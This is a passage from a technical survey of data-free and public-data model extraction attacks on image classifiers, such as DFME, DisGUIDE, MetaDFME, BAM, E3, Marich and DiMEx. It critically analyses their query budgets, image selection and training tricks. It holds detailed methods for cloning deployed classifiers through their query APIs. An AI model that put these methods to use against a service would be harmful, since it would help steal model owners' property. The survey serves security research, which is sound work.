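The generator makes only 300 × 256 = 76,800 images in the whole attack, so each leads to 500 queries on average. Reusing images avoids generating a new one for each of the 38.4 million queries. The query budget is still nearly twice DFME's, although halving it would lower clean accuracy by only two to four points. On CIFAR-100, the batches are twice as large, which raises the budget to 76.8 million queries.

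The 500 queries per image are also spread unevenly. The attacker draws at random from all images stored so far, so each stored image gets about $500/j$ queries in epoch $j$. By the end of training, an image from the first epoch has received about 3,140 queries, one from epoch 150 about 350, and one from the last epoch fewer than two. The first ten epochs produce 3% of the images but use 14.5% of the queries. These images are probably among the least useful, because the clone that guided the generator had barely begun to learn. Yuan and colleagues don't test whether favouring newer images would save queries.

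Attackers still have a reason to make new queries, though, because the clone's boundary moves as the clone improves. A high-entropy example is near the boundary when the attacker makes it, but may not be near the boundary later. The attacker could store the example with its label and train on it again, but would learn nothing about where the victim's boundary lies relative to the clone's new one.

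### Training again on old answers

*Replay* is the kind of reuse that saves queries. The attacker stores each image with the victim's label and later trains the clone on the pair again. In each round, MAZE trains the clone on five new batches and ten stored ones, so each label is used in three clone updates on average.

| Attack | What the attacker stores | Queries to use it again | Clone updates per label |
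|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAL | Nothing | – | 1 |
| DFHL-RS | Images | One each time | 1 |
| MAZE | Images and labels | None | 3 |
| DisGUIDE | Images and labels | None | 4 |

Kariyappa and colleagues ran MAZE with and without replay and found that replay raised the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average. They say this is because replay keeps the clone from forgetting earlier samples and discourages the generator from making similar ones again, since the generator is trained to produce images on which clone and victim disagree. A simpler explanation is that the version with replay trains the clone three times as much. Separating these effects would have required a third version that repeated only the newest batches.

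DisGUIDE stores the latest million samples for replay, replacing the oldest as new ones arrive. Rosenthal and colleagues tested stores of between 50,000 and 1 million samples on CIFAR-10, with soft labels and 8 million queries, and the clone's accuracy stayed close to 93% throughout. At 256 images per batch, a store of 50,000 covers only the last 195 rounds of a 31,250-round attack. If the clone badly needed to keep training on early samples, a store this small should have lowered its accuracy. Replay in DisGUIDE therefore seems to work mainly by giving the clone more training on recent samples.

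Replaying five stored batches per round instead of three raised accuracy from 93.36% to 93.74%, but lengthened the attack from 11.2 hours to 15.2. Rosenthal and colleagues chose three as a compromise. They don't report a run without replay, so replay's full contribution to DisGUIDE's accuracy is unknown.

### Keeping the old label for an altered image

An attacker can also make several training images from one answer. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) combine this with queries near the decision boundary in an attack called QEDG, described in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*. They object to earlier attacks in which the generator and the clone in effect cooperate, because the generator then makes images that the clone can already classify easily.

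QEDG trains its generator with two losses. The variance loss favours images near a decision boundary, where the clone's class probabilities are close together. The diversity loss spreads the images over the classes so that they don't all lie near the same part of the boundary. The victim returns hard labels, and the attacker keeps the labelled images in a bank.

The attacker then flips and rotates images from the bank and trains the clone on the new versions with the original labels. Flips and quarter turns alone can give a square image eight versions, so one query could in principle supply eight training examples. DFHL-RS alters images in similar ways but queries the victim on every result, as does IDEAL's code. QEDG avoids these queries by assuming that the victim would give the altered image the same label.

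The assumption that an altered image keeps its original label is least reliable near the boundary, where a small change can change the victim's answer. The labels of the most useful queries are therefore also the riskiest to reuse. QEDG alters only images that the clone and the victim label the same way. This reduces the risk, but the victim may still give the mirror image of such an image a different label.

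The assumption can also fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so rotation is a poor choice for copying a digit classifier. Photograph classifiers are often trained on mirrored images but rarely on upside-down ones, so their predictions may change when an image is rotated. Synthetic images make the problem worse because they may contain no object that a person would recognise in both versions. Each wrong label trains the clone on an answer the victim would not give, and the attacker can detect the error only by making the query that the method was meant to save.

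Pei and colleagues report that their attack gets better results than earlier ones while using fewer queries, both on five datasets and against a classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure. They score clones by fidelity, which suits the method because a clone with a better-placed boundary should repeat more of the victim's mistakes.

### When the generator drifts

Each time the attacker updates the generator, the images it makes change, and the clone may get worse at earlier kinds of images as it trains on new ones. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, a general problem for networks that learn from changing data. Attacks that start a new generator every epoch, such as IDEAL and DFHL-RS, also risk it. Yuan and colleagues store all their images partly for this reason.

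Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, point out that forgetting is a particular problem for an attacker without data. When they ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the clone's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker with real test images could save the clone at regular intervals and keep the best version, but a data-free attacker can't tell which version is best and has to accept whatever accuracy the clone has when the queries run out.

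Drift may not account for all of that difference. The original DisGUIDE lowers the clone's learning rate after 80% of the budget, which for a budget of 10 million queries is at 8 million, between the two measurements. A lower learning rate usually makes a network's accuracy higher and steadier. If the run kept this schedule, some of the 23-point rise would have come from it.

The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose, MetaDFME, keeps DisGUIDE's two clones and its two goals for the generator, disagreement and class balance. It borrows from meta-learning, which trains a network so that a few further updates are enough to adapt it to a new task. One round goes as follows:

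1. The attacker copies the base generator and updates the copy twice, so that its images suit the current clones.
2. The attacker moves the base generator's weights $\theta$ part of the way towards the copy's weights $\hat\theta$, using the rule $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat\theta - \theta)$.
3. The copy makes a batch of images, and the attacker queries the victim on them and trains both clones on the answers.
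4. The clones train again on stored images and labels, as in DisGUIDE.

The next round starts from the base generator, not from the adapted copy. If $\epsilon$ were 1, the two would be the same and the method would reduce to ordinary training. With a smaller $\epsilon$, the base generator keeps what successive copies have in common and is less influenced by features that suited the clones in only one round, so the images should change less from round to round.

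With the same hard-label budgets, MetaDFME's clones ended up more accurate than DisGUIDE's on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Queries | Victim | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 95.06% | 79.96% | 90.26% |
| SVHN | 2 million | 96.48% | 95.40% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 95.55% | 81.82% | 85.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 77.28% | 50.21% | 56.42% |

To measure stability, Nguyen and colleagues tested the clone every 200 rounds and averaged the results within each quarter of the budget. In the second quarter on CIFAR-10, the average was 61.20% ± 2.01 points for DisGUIDE and 76.37% ± 0.46 for MetaDFME. These margins are for the averages, and individual clones vary much more. Each quarter has about 49 measurements, so if they computed the margins in the usual way, a typical DisGUIDE clone was about 7 points from the average and a typical MetaDFME clone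 1.6 points. Some of this spread comes from the clone steadily improving during the quarter. By the last quarter, the same calculation gives 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.2 for MetaDFME, so an attacker who uses the whole budget has much less risk of getting a poor clone than one who stops halfway.

The evidence that meta-learning improves the final accuracy is weaker. MetaDFME updates its generator twice per round, while DisGUIDE updates it once. On CIFAR-10, MetaDFME's clone scored 85.24% and DisGUIDE's scored 81.82%. MetaDFME's score fell to 81.00% with one update per round and 83.22% with five. The improvement over DisGUIDE could come from the additional generator update or from chance, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report a run of DisGUIDE with two updates.

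DisGUIDE also did worse in these tests than in its own paper, where it reached 87.93% with only 8 million queries. DFME fell even further, to 59.09% with 30 million soft-label queries, compared with the published 88.1% with 20 million. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that DisGUIDE's victim was trained on images scaled to the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the generator's output. An attacker would rarely know the exact range a victim expects, so they removed this match for all the attacks, which probably affected the results. If the input range is responsible, the published budgets depend on knowing that range, and an attacker might first have to use queries to find it out.

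### Searching for the victim's own boundary

DFHL-RS and QEDG bring images to the clone's boundary because the attacker can find that boundary without querying the victim. In *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024) search for the victim's boundary instead. They argue that too many different boundaries fit the same confident samples. Adversarial examples designed for a clone with the wrong boundary are less likely to fool the victim.

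The BAM attack uses an evolutionary search. The attacker queries the victim on a population of images, keeps those the victim is least confident about, and changes them at random to produce the next generation. BAM doesn't combine pairs of surviving images, as evolutionary searches often do, because it aims to cover the whole boundary rather than converge on a single best image. Each queried image also becomes a training example for the clone.

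This gives BAM an advantage over DFME, which uses separate queries to train its generator and its clone. BAM's search can also find places where the clone is confidently wrong, because it doesn't rely on the clone to locate the boundary. However, the search can't use exact gradients, so it depends on random changes, most of which are unhelpful when an image has thousands of pixel values. The method as described also needs a service that returns probabilities, not just hard labels, because it ranks images by the victim's confidence.

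Biton Dor and Mirsky tested BAM on three datasets and report that it needed 10 to 600 times fewer queries than the four attacks they compared it with, while accuracy rose by 4–16%. At best, it used 4.3 queries per example in the victim's training set, which would be 215,000 queries for a training set the size of CIFAR-10's. The average success rate of adversarial examples transferred from the clone to the victim rose from 60% to 82%, which supports their argument about boundaries more directly than accuracy does.

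The factor of 600 reflects the high query counts of the other attacks as much as BAM's efficiency. Biton Dor and Mirsky write that earlier attacks can need more than 10 million queries to copy a Fashion-MNIST classifier. CaBaGe has since reached 81.45% on that dataset with 100,000 hard labels. A comparison with CaBaGe or DisGUIDE would probably show a much smaller reduction in queries.

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Data-Free Model Stealing*, present TandemGAN, an attack that divides the search between two generator networks. One explores the space of possible images, and the other concentrates on the kinds that have proved most useful for training the clone. The attack doesn't need the victim's probabilities. On four datasets, the clones reached between 67% and 96% of their victims' accuracy, up to 2.5 times the result of the best earlier attack. These figures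 measure the quality of the clones, so they don't establish that dividing the search saves queries.

All of these searches may be limited in what they can achieve. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al., 2024) found that access to data from the victim's distribution matters more to whether extraction succeeds than how the attacker chooses queries. This fits Jagielski and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, where an attacker who had the unlabelled training images needed only 250 queries.

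## Selecting public images by the meaning of their class names

An attacker who lacks the victim's training data can still download public photographs. When Truong and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 victim, CIFAR-100 photographs worked far better than images of house numbers or digits. The CIFAR-100 clone reached 93.5% accuracy, close to the 95.2% of a clone trained on CIFAR-10 images. Each test used at most 50,000 different images, so an attacker who stored the victim's answers could have trained the CIFAR-100 clone with 50,000 queries. DFME used 400 times as many queries and produced a less accurate clone.

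When CIFAR-10 images were blended pixel by pixel with SVHN or MNIST images, the clone's accuracy fell as the share of CIFAR-10 shrank. The choice of images mattered much less for an SVHN victim. MNIST digits gave a clone with 89.5% accuracy, and SVHN images from only five of the ten classes gave 96.1%, almost the same as the victim's 96.2%. If the test of that second clone covered all ten digits, the clone must have learned the missing five from the small probabilities in the victim's answers.

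Truong and colleagues concluded that a good substitute dataset for a complex task might cost an attacker nearly as much as training a model from scratch. Zhu, Hu and colleagues argue in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) that such a dataset can cost almost nothing. Their attack, E3, takes its queries from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and uses the class names to decide how many images to take from each class.

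### How E3 selects images

The attacker has to know the names of the victim's classes, such as "cat" and "truck" for CIFAR-10. A text encoder, a network that turns a word or phrase into a vector, gives similar vectors to names with similar meanings. Zhu and colleagues use the encoder from MobileCLIP, a small model trained to match pictures with captions. With $a_i$ for the vector of ImageNet class $i$ and $t_j$ for the vector of the victim's class $j$, the attacker computes

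$$s_i=\sum_{j}\frac{a_i\cdot t_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|t_j\|},\qquad s_i'=\frac{s_i-\min s}{\max s-\min s},\qquad p_i=s_i'\,\frac{Q}{N}$$

These formulas can be computed without any queries. Each term of the sum is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is close to 1 when the names mean nearly the same thing. The middle formula rescales the sums so that the least similar ImageNet class gets 0 and the most similar gets 1. $Q$ is the query budget, $N$ is the number of images in the whole collection, and $p_i$ is the probability of picking any given image from class $i$.

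Suppose the victim has only the classes "cat" and "truck", the public collection has four classes of 1,000 images each, and the budget is 260 queries. The cosines here are invented:

| Public class | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "truck" | Sum | Rescaled | Images selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 120 |
| Fire engine | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 100 |
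| Mushroom | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 40 |
| Volcano | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The formula as printed would select only about 141 images, because the rescaled similarities average less than 1. The last column scales the numbers up to use the whole budget, and a working implementation must do something similar.

The selection differs only slightly from a random one. With 100,000 queries and 1,000 ImageNet classes, random sampling takes about 100 images per class. If the rescaled similarities average 0.5, E3 takes about 200 from the most similar class and fewer from the others. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose this mild preference. When they plotted a trained network's representations of the images, the 100 most similar classes covered much the same region as CIFAR-10, but the 100 least similar also seemed to contain useful features.

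Adding up the cosines tends to give animal names a higher total than vehicle names, even if both match one of the victim's classes equally well, because six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. Using only the highest cosine for each public class would avoid this. E3 also does not balance the labels the victim returns, although DFMS-HL, DisGUIDE and CaBaGe all do.

### How E3 trains the clone

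The attacker queries the victim once on each selected image, stores the probabilities and trains the clone on them repeatedly. For most of the training, the clone's input is a random crop of each image, shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, while its target is still the victim's answer for the full 32 × 32 image. The last epochs use the full images. The smaller images have 56% as many pixels, which saves computing time. The crops also keep the clone from memorising the answers. With full-size images throughout, the clone's training loss soon fell almost to zero, so it had little more to learn from the stored answers. Like QEDG, E3 assumes that the victim's answer still holds after the attacker alters the image, which is doubtful when a crop cuts out the main object.

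E3 also makes better use of the victim's small probabilities. A trained classifier is often so confident that every class but one gets a probability near zero and hardly affects the loss. When engineers distil their own models, they often divide the logits by a *temperature* $\tau$ greater than 1, which evens out the probabilities. An attacker doesn't see the logits but can compute the same result from the probabilities:

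$$\frac{e^{v_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}\;=\;\frac{V_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/\tau}}$$

By definition, $V_k = e^{v_k}/S$, where $S=\sum_j e^{v_j}$ is the same for every class. Raising both sides to the power $1/\tau$ gives $V_k^{1/\tau}=e^{v_k/\tau}/S^{1/\tau}$. The factor $S^{1/\tau}$ cancels when the attacker divides by the sum over all classes. For example, if the victim returns 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, a temperature of 10 changes these to 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24. The clone can now learn that the victim gave the second class a higher probability than the third.

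Zhu and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that temperature scaling works when an attacker sees only probabilities. But DFME had already recovered the logits from the probabilities, up to a constant, and dividing those logits by $\tau$ gives the same result. Truong and colleagues also tried temperatures up to 10 in their tests of substitute data.

E3 uses a temperature of 1,000 with ImageNet images. At such a high temperature, the gradient of the loss with respect to the clone's logit $c_k$ is approximately

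$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial c_k}\;\approx\;\frac{c_k-v_k}{K\tau^2}$$

if both sets of logits average zero. The clone is then learning to match the victim's logits, much as DFME's clone does with the $\ell_1$ loss. Raising the temperature further changes only the scale of the gradient, which probably explains why accuracy levelled off above a temperature of about 10.

The last part of E3 adjusts the clone while it is in use. The final layer of the clone has one weight vector $w_i$ per class, and an image gets the class whose vector best matches its features. For each class, the attacker keeps the $k$ images that the clone has assigned to it with the lowest entropy, and updates the vector by

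$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(x_{ij})$$

where $f(x_{ij})$ stands for the features of the *j*-th of these images. The new vectors reflect the images that the clone's users actually send, and the adjustment needs neither true labels nor queries. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which discards the old vectors completely.

Image selection, the small crops and the final adjustment would all work with hard labels. Only the temperature step strictly requires soft labels, because no temperature can change a hard label's zeros. Rounding causes the same problem, since a service that reports two decimal places would turn 0.001 into 0.00. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that many real services return only the top class. Zhu and colleagues report no hard-label results for E3.

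Training a clone on hard labels instead of soft ones could greatly reduce its accuracy, especially with many classes. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) compared the two after querying several victims on 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Hard labels lowered the clone's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0% for a classifier of 200 bird species, and from 68.5% to 41.9% for one with 256 kinds of object. For traffic signs, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%. For CIFAR-10, the paper's results table shows a fall from 71.1% to 53.6%, although its text describes the loss as low or zero.

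### Selecting images by the clone's uncertainty

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, also take queries from public collections, but they select images with the help of the clone. Their attack needs only hard labels and doesn't require the names of the victim's classes. The attacker queries the victim on a few randomly chosen images, trains a first clone on the answers, and then repeats these steps:

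1. The attacker runs the clone on every image not yet queried and keeps those with the highest prediction entropy.
2. For each of these images, the attacker computes the gradient of the entropy with respect to the pixels. The attacker sorts the gradients into as many clusters as there are classes and keeps the images nearest the cluster centres, so that the selection stays varied.
3. The attacker looks up the earlier queries on which the clone still disagrees most with the victim's recorded answers, and keeps only the new images whose pixels are closest to them.
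4. The attacker queries the victim on the images that remain and trains the clone on all the answers so far.

If step 1 keeps 1,000 images and steps 2 and 3 each discard half, a round takes 250 queries. Marich gets its predictions for candidate images from the clone, so they don't add to the query budget. Zhu and colleagues object that active selection increases both queries and computation because it needs predictions for every candidate image, but their point about queries doesn't apply to Marich.

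Karmakar and Basu derive the steps from an objective that adds the entropy of the clone's predictions and subtracts the mismatch between clone and victim. Maximising this objective as printed would favour images on which the two models already agree, the opposite of step 3. Step 3 is still a sensible rule of thumb, but its justification has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, Marich used 8,429 ImageNet queries to copy a CIFAR-10 victim that was 91.82% accurate. Its clone reached 56.11%, while the best of five simpler selection rules, including random choice, reached 42.05%. Marich's selection method thus added at least 14 points of accuracy at this small budget. Karmakar and Basu also used the clone to guess which images had been in the victim's training data. They were right 90.40% of the time, compared with 93.61% when they used the victim itself. But the images from outside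 the training data were handwritten letters, which are easy to distinguish from photographs of animals and vehicles.

### How E3 compares with other attacks

Zhu and colleagues compared E3 with Marich, DFME, IDEAL, CloudLeak and SPSG. The last two attacks alter public photographs before querying the victim on them. In the table, victims and clones are ResNet-18 networks, and the victims' accuracy is 94.97% on CIFAR-10 and 77.33% on CIFAR-100. The last column compares running times for CIFAR-10 on the same type of graphics processor.

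| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Running time ÷ E3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 20 million | 40.61% | 7.27% | 5.0 |
| IDEAL | 250,000 (300,000 for CIFAR-100) | 65.22% | 19.13% | 10.2 |
| CloudLeak | 500,000 | 87.65% | 53.89% | 4.7 |
| SPSG | 5 million | 88.07% | 62.37% | 4.8 |
| Marich | 100,000 | 90.66% | 69.49% | 2.4 |
| E3 without small crops | 100,000 | 94.23% | 74.94% | 1.2 |
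| E3 | 100,000 | 94.37% | 72.31% | 1.0 |

The accuracy of E3's CIFAR-10 clone was less than a percentage point below its victim's. With the same number of queries, E3 was more accurate than Marich by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. Against larger ResNet-34 victims, the differences were 5.2 and 2.4 points. On CIFAR-100, DFME took 5.1 times as long to run as E3, IDEAL 11.4 times and Marich 2.9 times.

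In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues highlight E3's lead of more than 50 points over DFME. This is a poor measure of E3's advantage, because Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy with DFME on the same budget of 20 million queries. E3 would lead that result by about six points, with 200 times fewer queries. Zhu and colleagues also report only accuracy, so E3's fidelity is uncertain, especially on CIFAR-100.

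### Where the accuracy comes from

Selecting images by class name contributes very little. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points over randomly chosen ImageNet images. Two runs could easily differ by that much by chance, since E3's accuracy varied by about 0.26 points from run to run. Replacing the ImageNet selection with CIFAR-100 photographs lowered accuracy by 1.22 points, but CIFAR-100 has only 60,000 images, so having fewer images could explain some of the loss.

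The adjustment during use raised accuracy by 0.02 points. It helped more when Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the test images, raising accuracy from 79.19% to 79.71%, but runs in that test varied by more than 0.8 points. The small crops added 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and cut the running time by 13%. On CIFAR-100 they lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that more training on full-size images would help.

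These three parts add up to about half a point on CIFAR-10, so they can't explain the 3.7-point lead over Marich. Results from several experiments give a better idea of where the lead comes from. The figure for E3 with random ImageNet images is E3's full result minus 0.37 points. Knockoff Nets is an older attack that uses ordinary distillation.

| Training method | Images | Number of images | Clone's accuracy | Clone ÷ victim |
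|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues' distillation | CIFAR-100 | up to 50,000 | 93.5% | 0.98 |
| Knockoff Nets, run by Atli and colleagues | ImageNet, random | 100,000 | 88.2% | 0.93 |
| Knockoff Nets, run by Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.56% | 0.96 |
| E3 | ImageNet, random | 100,000 | 94.0% | 0.99 |
| E3 | ImageNet, by class name | 100,000 | 94.37% | 0.99 |
| E3 | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.48% | 1.01 |

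Most of the saving in queries comes from using real photographs. Even with random selection and ordinary training, 100,000 photographs produced a clone as accurate as DFME's best with 20 million queries. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that outside model extraction, too, photographs retrieved from a public collection were better training data than synthetic images.

The rest of the improvement seems to come from better training. E3 with ImageNet photographs did better than Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-10 images, though it had twice as many images to learn from. The most likely reason is a higher temperature, which Zhu and colleagues found sped up training and gave a clearly more accurate clone. A higher temperature also makes the loss behave like a comparison of logits, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, comparing logits gave much better clones than the ordinary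 KL loss. Raising the temperature could also improve other attacks that receive soft labels, whatever images they use.

Truong and colleagues had come close to E3's result with half as many images, but their images came from CIFAR-100, which is closely related to CIFAR-10. E3's more useful finding may be that a general image collection works just as well.

Marich's results suggest that selection matters more when the budget is small. Its selection added at least 14 points at 8,429 queries, while E3's added only 0.37 points at 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 photographs includes many that resemble each of the victim's classes, but a sample of 8,000 may include only a few. However, the two papers also use different selection methods and types of label, and neither tests E3's selection with a small budget.

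### Whether E3 is data-free

Zhu and colleagues call their attack data-free because the attacker has no images from the victim's training distribution. Karmakar and Basu reserve the term for attacks that start from random noise and describe their own approach as "data-selection". Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found the term used in two senses. The strict sense allows no real images at any stage, while the looser one allows them for training a generator but not for training the clone.

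E3 meets neither definition, because its clone trains directly on photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues use the looser one, but acknowledge that an attacker who trains a generator on public photographs needs the same data as one who sends the photographs to the victim. They put Marich in a separate category for attacks that use real images from outside the victim's task, and E3 fits that category too.

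The label matters because Oliynyk and colleagues consider a comparison fair only if the attackers start with the same knowledge. By that standard, Marich, CloudLeak and SPSG can reasonably be compared with E3, while DFME and IDEAL solve a harder problem. Even Marich's attacker knows less than E3's attacker, who has the class names and a text encoder trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report such pretrained models as part of what the attacker has.

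There is a practical argument for ignoring the distinction. Atli and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has no access to natural images, since public datasets and search engines supply them for almost any subject. The images don't need class labels. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* selects photographs by searching their captions for a class name or by comparing the pictures with a text description. Services usually return class names with their predictions, so E3's attacker would often learn the names from a few ordinary queries.

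However, ImageNet overlaps heavily with CIFAR-10. It includes many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, bird, truck and ship. The victim labelled few of Atli and colleagues' 100,000 ImageNet photographs "horse" or "deer", and their clone was 17 points less accurate than the victim on horses and 11 points less accurate on deer. On the other eight classes the gap was between 2 and 7 points. If all of a classifier's classes are as poorly represented in public collections as horses are in ImageNet, an attacker may find few useful photographs.

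The public images don't always need to share classes with the victim, though. ImageNet has no classes in common with the GTSRB traffic signs, yet Atli and colleagues used its images to copy a traffic-sign classifier that was 98.1% accurate, and their clone reached 94.8%. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which probably helped. When the victim was a small network trained from scratch to 91.5% accuracy, the clone reached only 54.5%.

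Medical images are closer to the private data that data-free attacks are meant to work without. Atli and colleagues also copied a classifier that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The victim's accuracy was 71.1%, and the clone trained on random ImageNet photographs reached 53.5%. E3's selection method would probably not have helped much, because a text encoder can't use class names such as "mild" and "severe" to find retina photographs in ImageNet.

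## Starting from a pretrained image generator

Selecting public photographs doesn't help when no public collection has suitable ones. The attacker could instead train a generator from scratch, as DFME and DisGUIDE do, but the first queries then reveal very little about the victim. A new generator has random weights, so its images look like static, and the victim's labels for static usually reveal little about how it classifies photographs. The first clone also has random weights and can't guide the generator towards better images. In DisGUIDE, for example, two untrained clones disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the victim. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) calls this the *cold start* problem.

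In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran several earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 with only 5,000 hard-label queries. DFME's clone reached 10.51% accuracy and DisGUIDE's reached 12.57%, compared with 10% for guessing, and both generators were still making images that looked like noise. These results are unsurprising, because 5,000 queries allow fewer than three rounds of DFME and about 19 of DisGUIDE.

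Thesia and Suthar say the slow start wastes thousands of queries, a trivial part of a budget of 20 million. But it can last much longer. In Miura and colleagues' runs of DFME, the clone was only 33.6% accurate after a million queries. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries needs useful images from the beginning, and a pretrained generator can supply them.

### What a diffusion model supplies

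The attacks in this section use versions of Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes images from text descriptions, called *prompts*. Its developers trained it on captioned images from LAION, a huge collection gathered from the web. They first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, its *latent code*, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. They then added random noise to the codes and trained a network to predict that noise, by minimising

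$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\varepsilon,t}\Big[\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent code $z$ after $t$ steps of added noise, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, and $\tau(y)$ is a numerical encoding of the caption $y$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise a little at a time, and decodes the result. None of this requires querying the victim.

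A latent code in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the 786,432 in a 512 × 512 colour image. The latent space is therefore much smaller to search when the victim takes images of that size. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so for a CIFAR-10 victim the latent space is larger than the pixel space. The main advantage must then be that most latent codes the attacker tries produce something like a photograph, while a random point in pixel space is static, as are the points near it.

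### How DiMEx picks its next query

DiMEx searches the latent space for images near the victim's decision boundary. Its measure of closeness is the entropy of the victim's answer. The attacker can't compute a gradient for this, so DiMEx uses *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws a random matrix $A$ with 16,384 rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is small, and keeps it fixed. Any list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers then gives a latent code $z = A\theta$, so the attacker searches over $d$ numbers instead of 16,384.
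2. The attacker fits a *Gaussian process* to the results so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the entropy at any untried $\theta$ and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. An *acquisition function* scores the untried points from these predictions, and the attacker takes the point with the highest score.
4. The attacker adds small random changes to that point's latent code to get a cloud of nearby codes, decodes them into images and queries the victim on each.
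5. The attacker stores the images and answers, adds the measured entropy to the Gaussian process and returns to step 2. When the budget runs out, the clone trains on everything stored.

A common acquisition function adds the predicted value and its uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts an entropy of 1.2 ± 0.1 at one point and 0.9 ± 0.6 at another. The scores are 1.3 and 1.5, so the attacker queries the second point, where the predicted entropy is lower but the actual entropy could be higher. This rule sends early queries to unexplored regions and concentrates later ones where entropy has been high.

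As in BAM, each answer both guides the search and trains the clone. DiMEx also doesn't rely on the clone to choose queries, so the clone's random starting weights don't make the queries worse.

The method as described doesn't work under Thesia and Suthar's stated threat model, in which the attacker receives only hard labels. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero and the Gaussian process has nothing to learn from. An attacker could count how many different labels the images in a cloud receive, but the paper doesn't mention this. It also doesn't mention a text prompt, and without one Stable Diffusion would be unlikely to produce the digit-like images the paper shows for SVHN.

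### DiMEx's results

Thesia and Suthar copied ResNet-34 victims into ResNet-18 clones on five datasets. STL-10 has ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10, but its images are 96 pixels square. The table gives fidelity with hard labels. "Best other" is the highest score among DFME, Knockoff Nets with public photographs, and BESA, an attack designed to steal image encoders.

| Dataset | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | Best other | DiMEx, 10,000 | Best other | DiMEx, 100,000 | Best other |
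|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 45.2% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 35.4% | 68.9% | 66.7% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% | 44.5% | 86.3% | 84.2% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 71.4% | 62.1% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 59.4% | 55.0% |

DiMEx leads on every dataset at 2,000 and 10,000 queries, but at 100,000 another attack overtakes it on every dataset except CIFAR-100. Starting from a pretrained generator helps less as the budget grows. The random matrix may also limit DiMEx at larger budgets, because it restricts the search to a small subset of the images that Stable Diffusion can make.

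The lead of over 16 points on SVHN highlighted in the paper's abstract is relative to DFME. Knockoff Nets was only 6.9 points behind on SVHN and 3.7 behind on STL-10. Querying with real photographs also avoids the cold start.

The paper's figures for DFME are hard to believe. It reports 85.2% on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard labels, while Beetham and colleagues got 68.40% from 20 million. Even the 25.1% at 2,000 queries would have to come from a single complete round, with one generator update and five clone updates. The victims started from weights trained on ImageNet. If the clones did too, that could explain part of the difference, but the paper doesn't report their starting weights. Its comparisons are weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

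### Images made from class names

In the attack by Shi and colleagues, the attacker generates images without any search, by putting each class name into the prompt "a photo of a …". The attacker makes 200,000 images this way with Stable Diffusion and shrinks them to the victim's input size. The attacker first trains the clone on these images, using the class in each prompt as the label, which takes no queries. The attacker then picks a subset with the same number of images per class, queries the victim once on each image and trains the clone further on the outputs.

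The table gives results for ResNet-34 victims and ResNet-18 clones. Each of the four datasets whose names begin with "Image" is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

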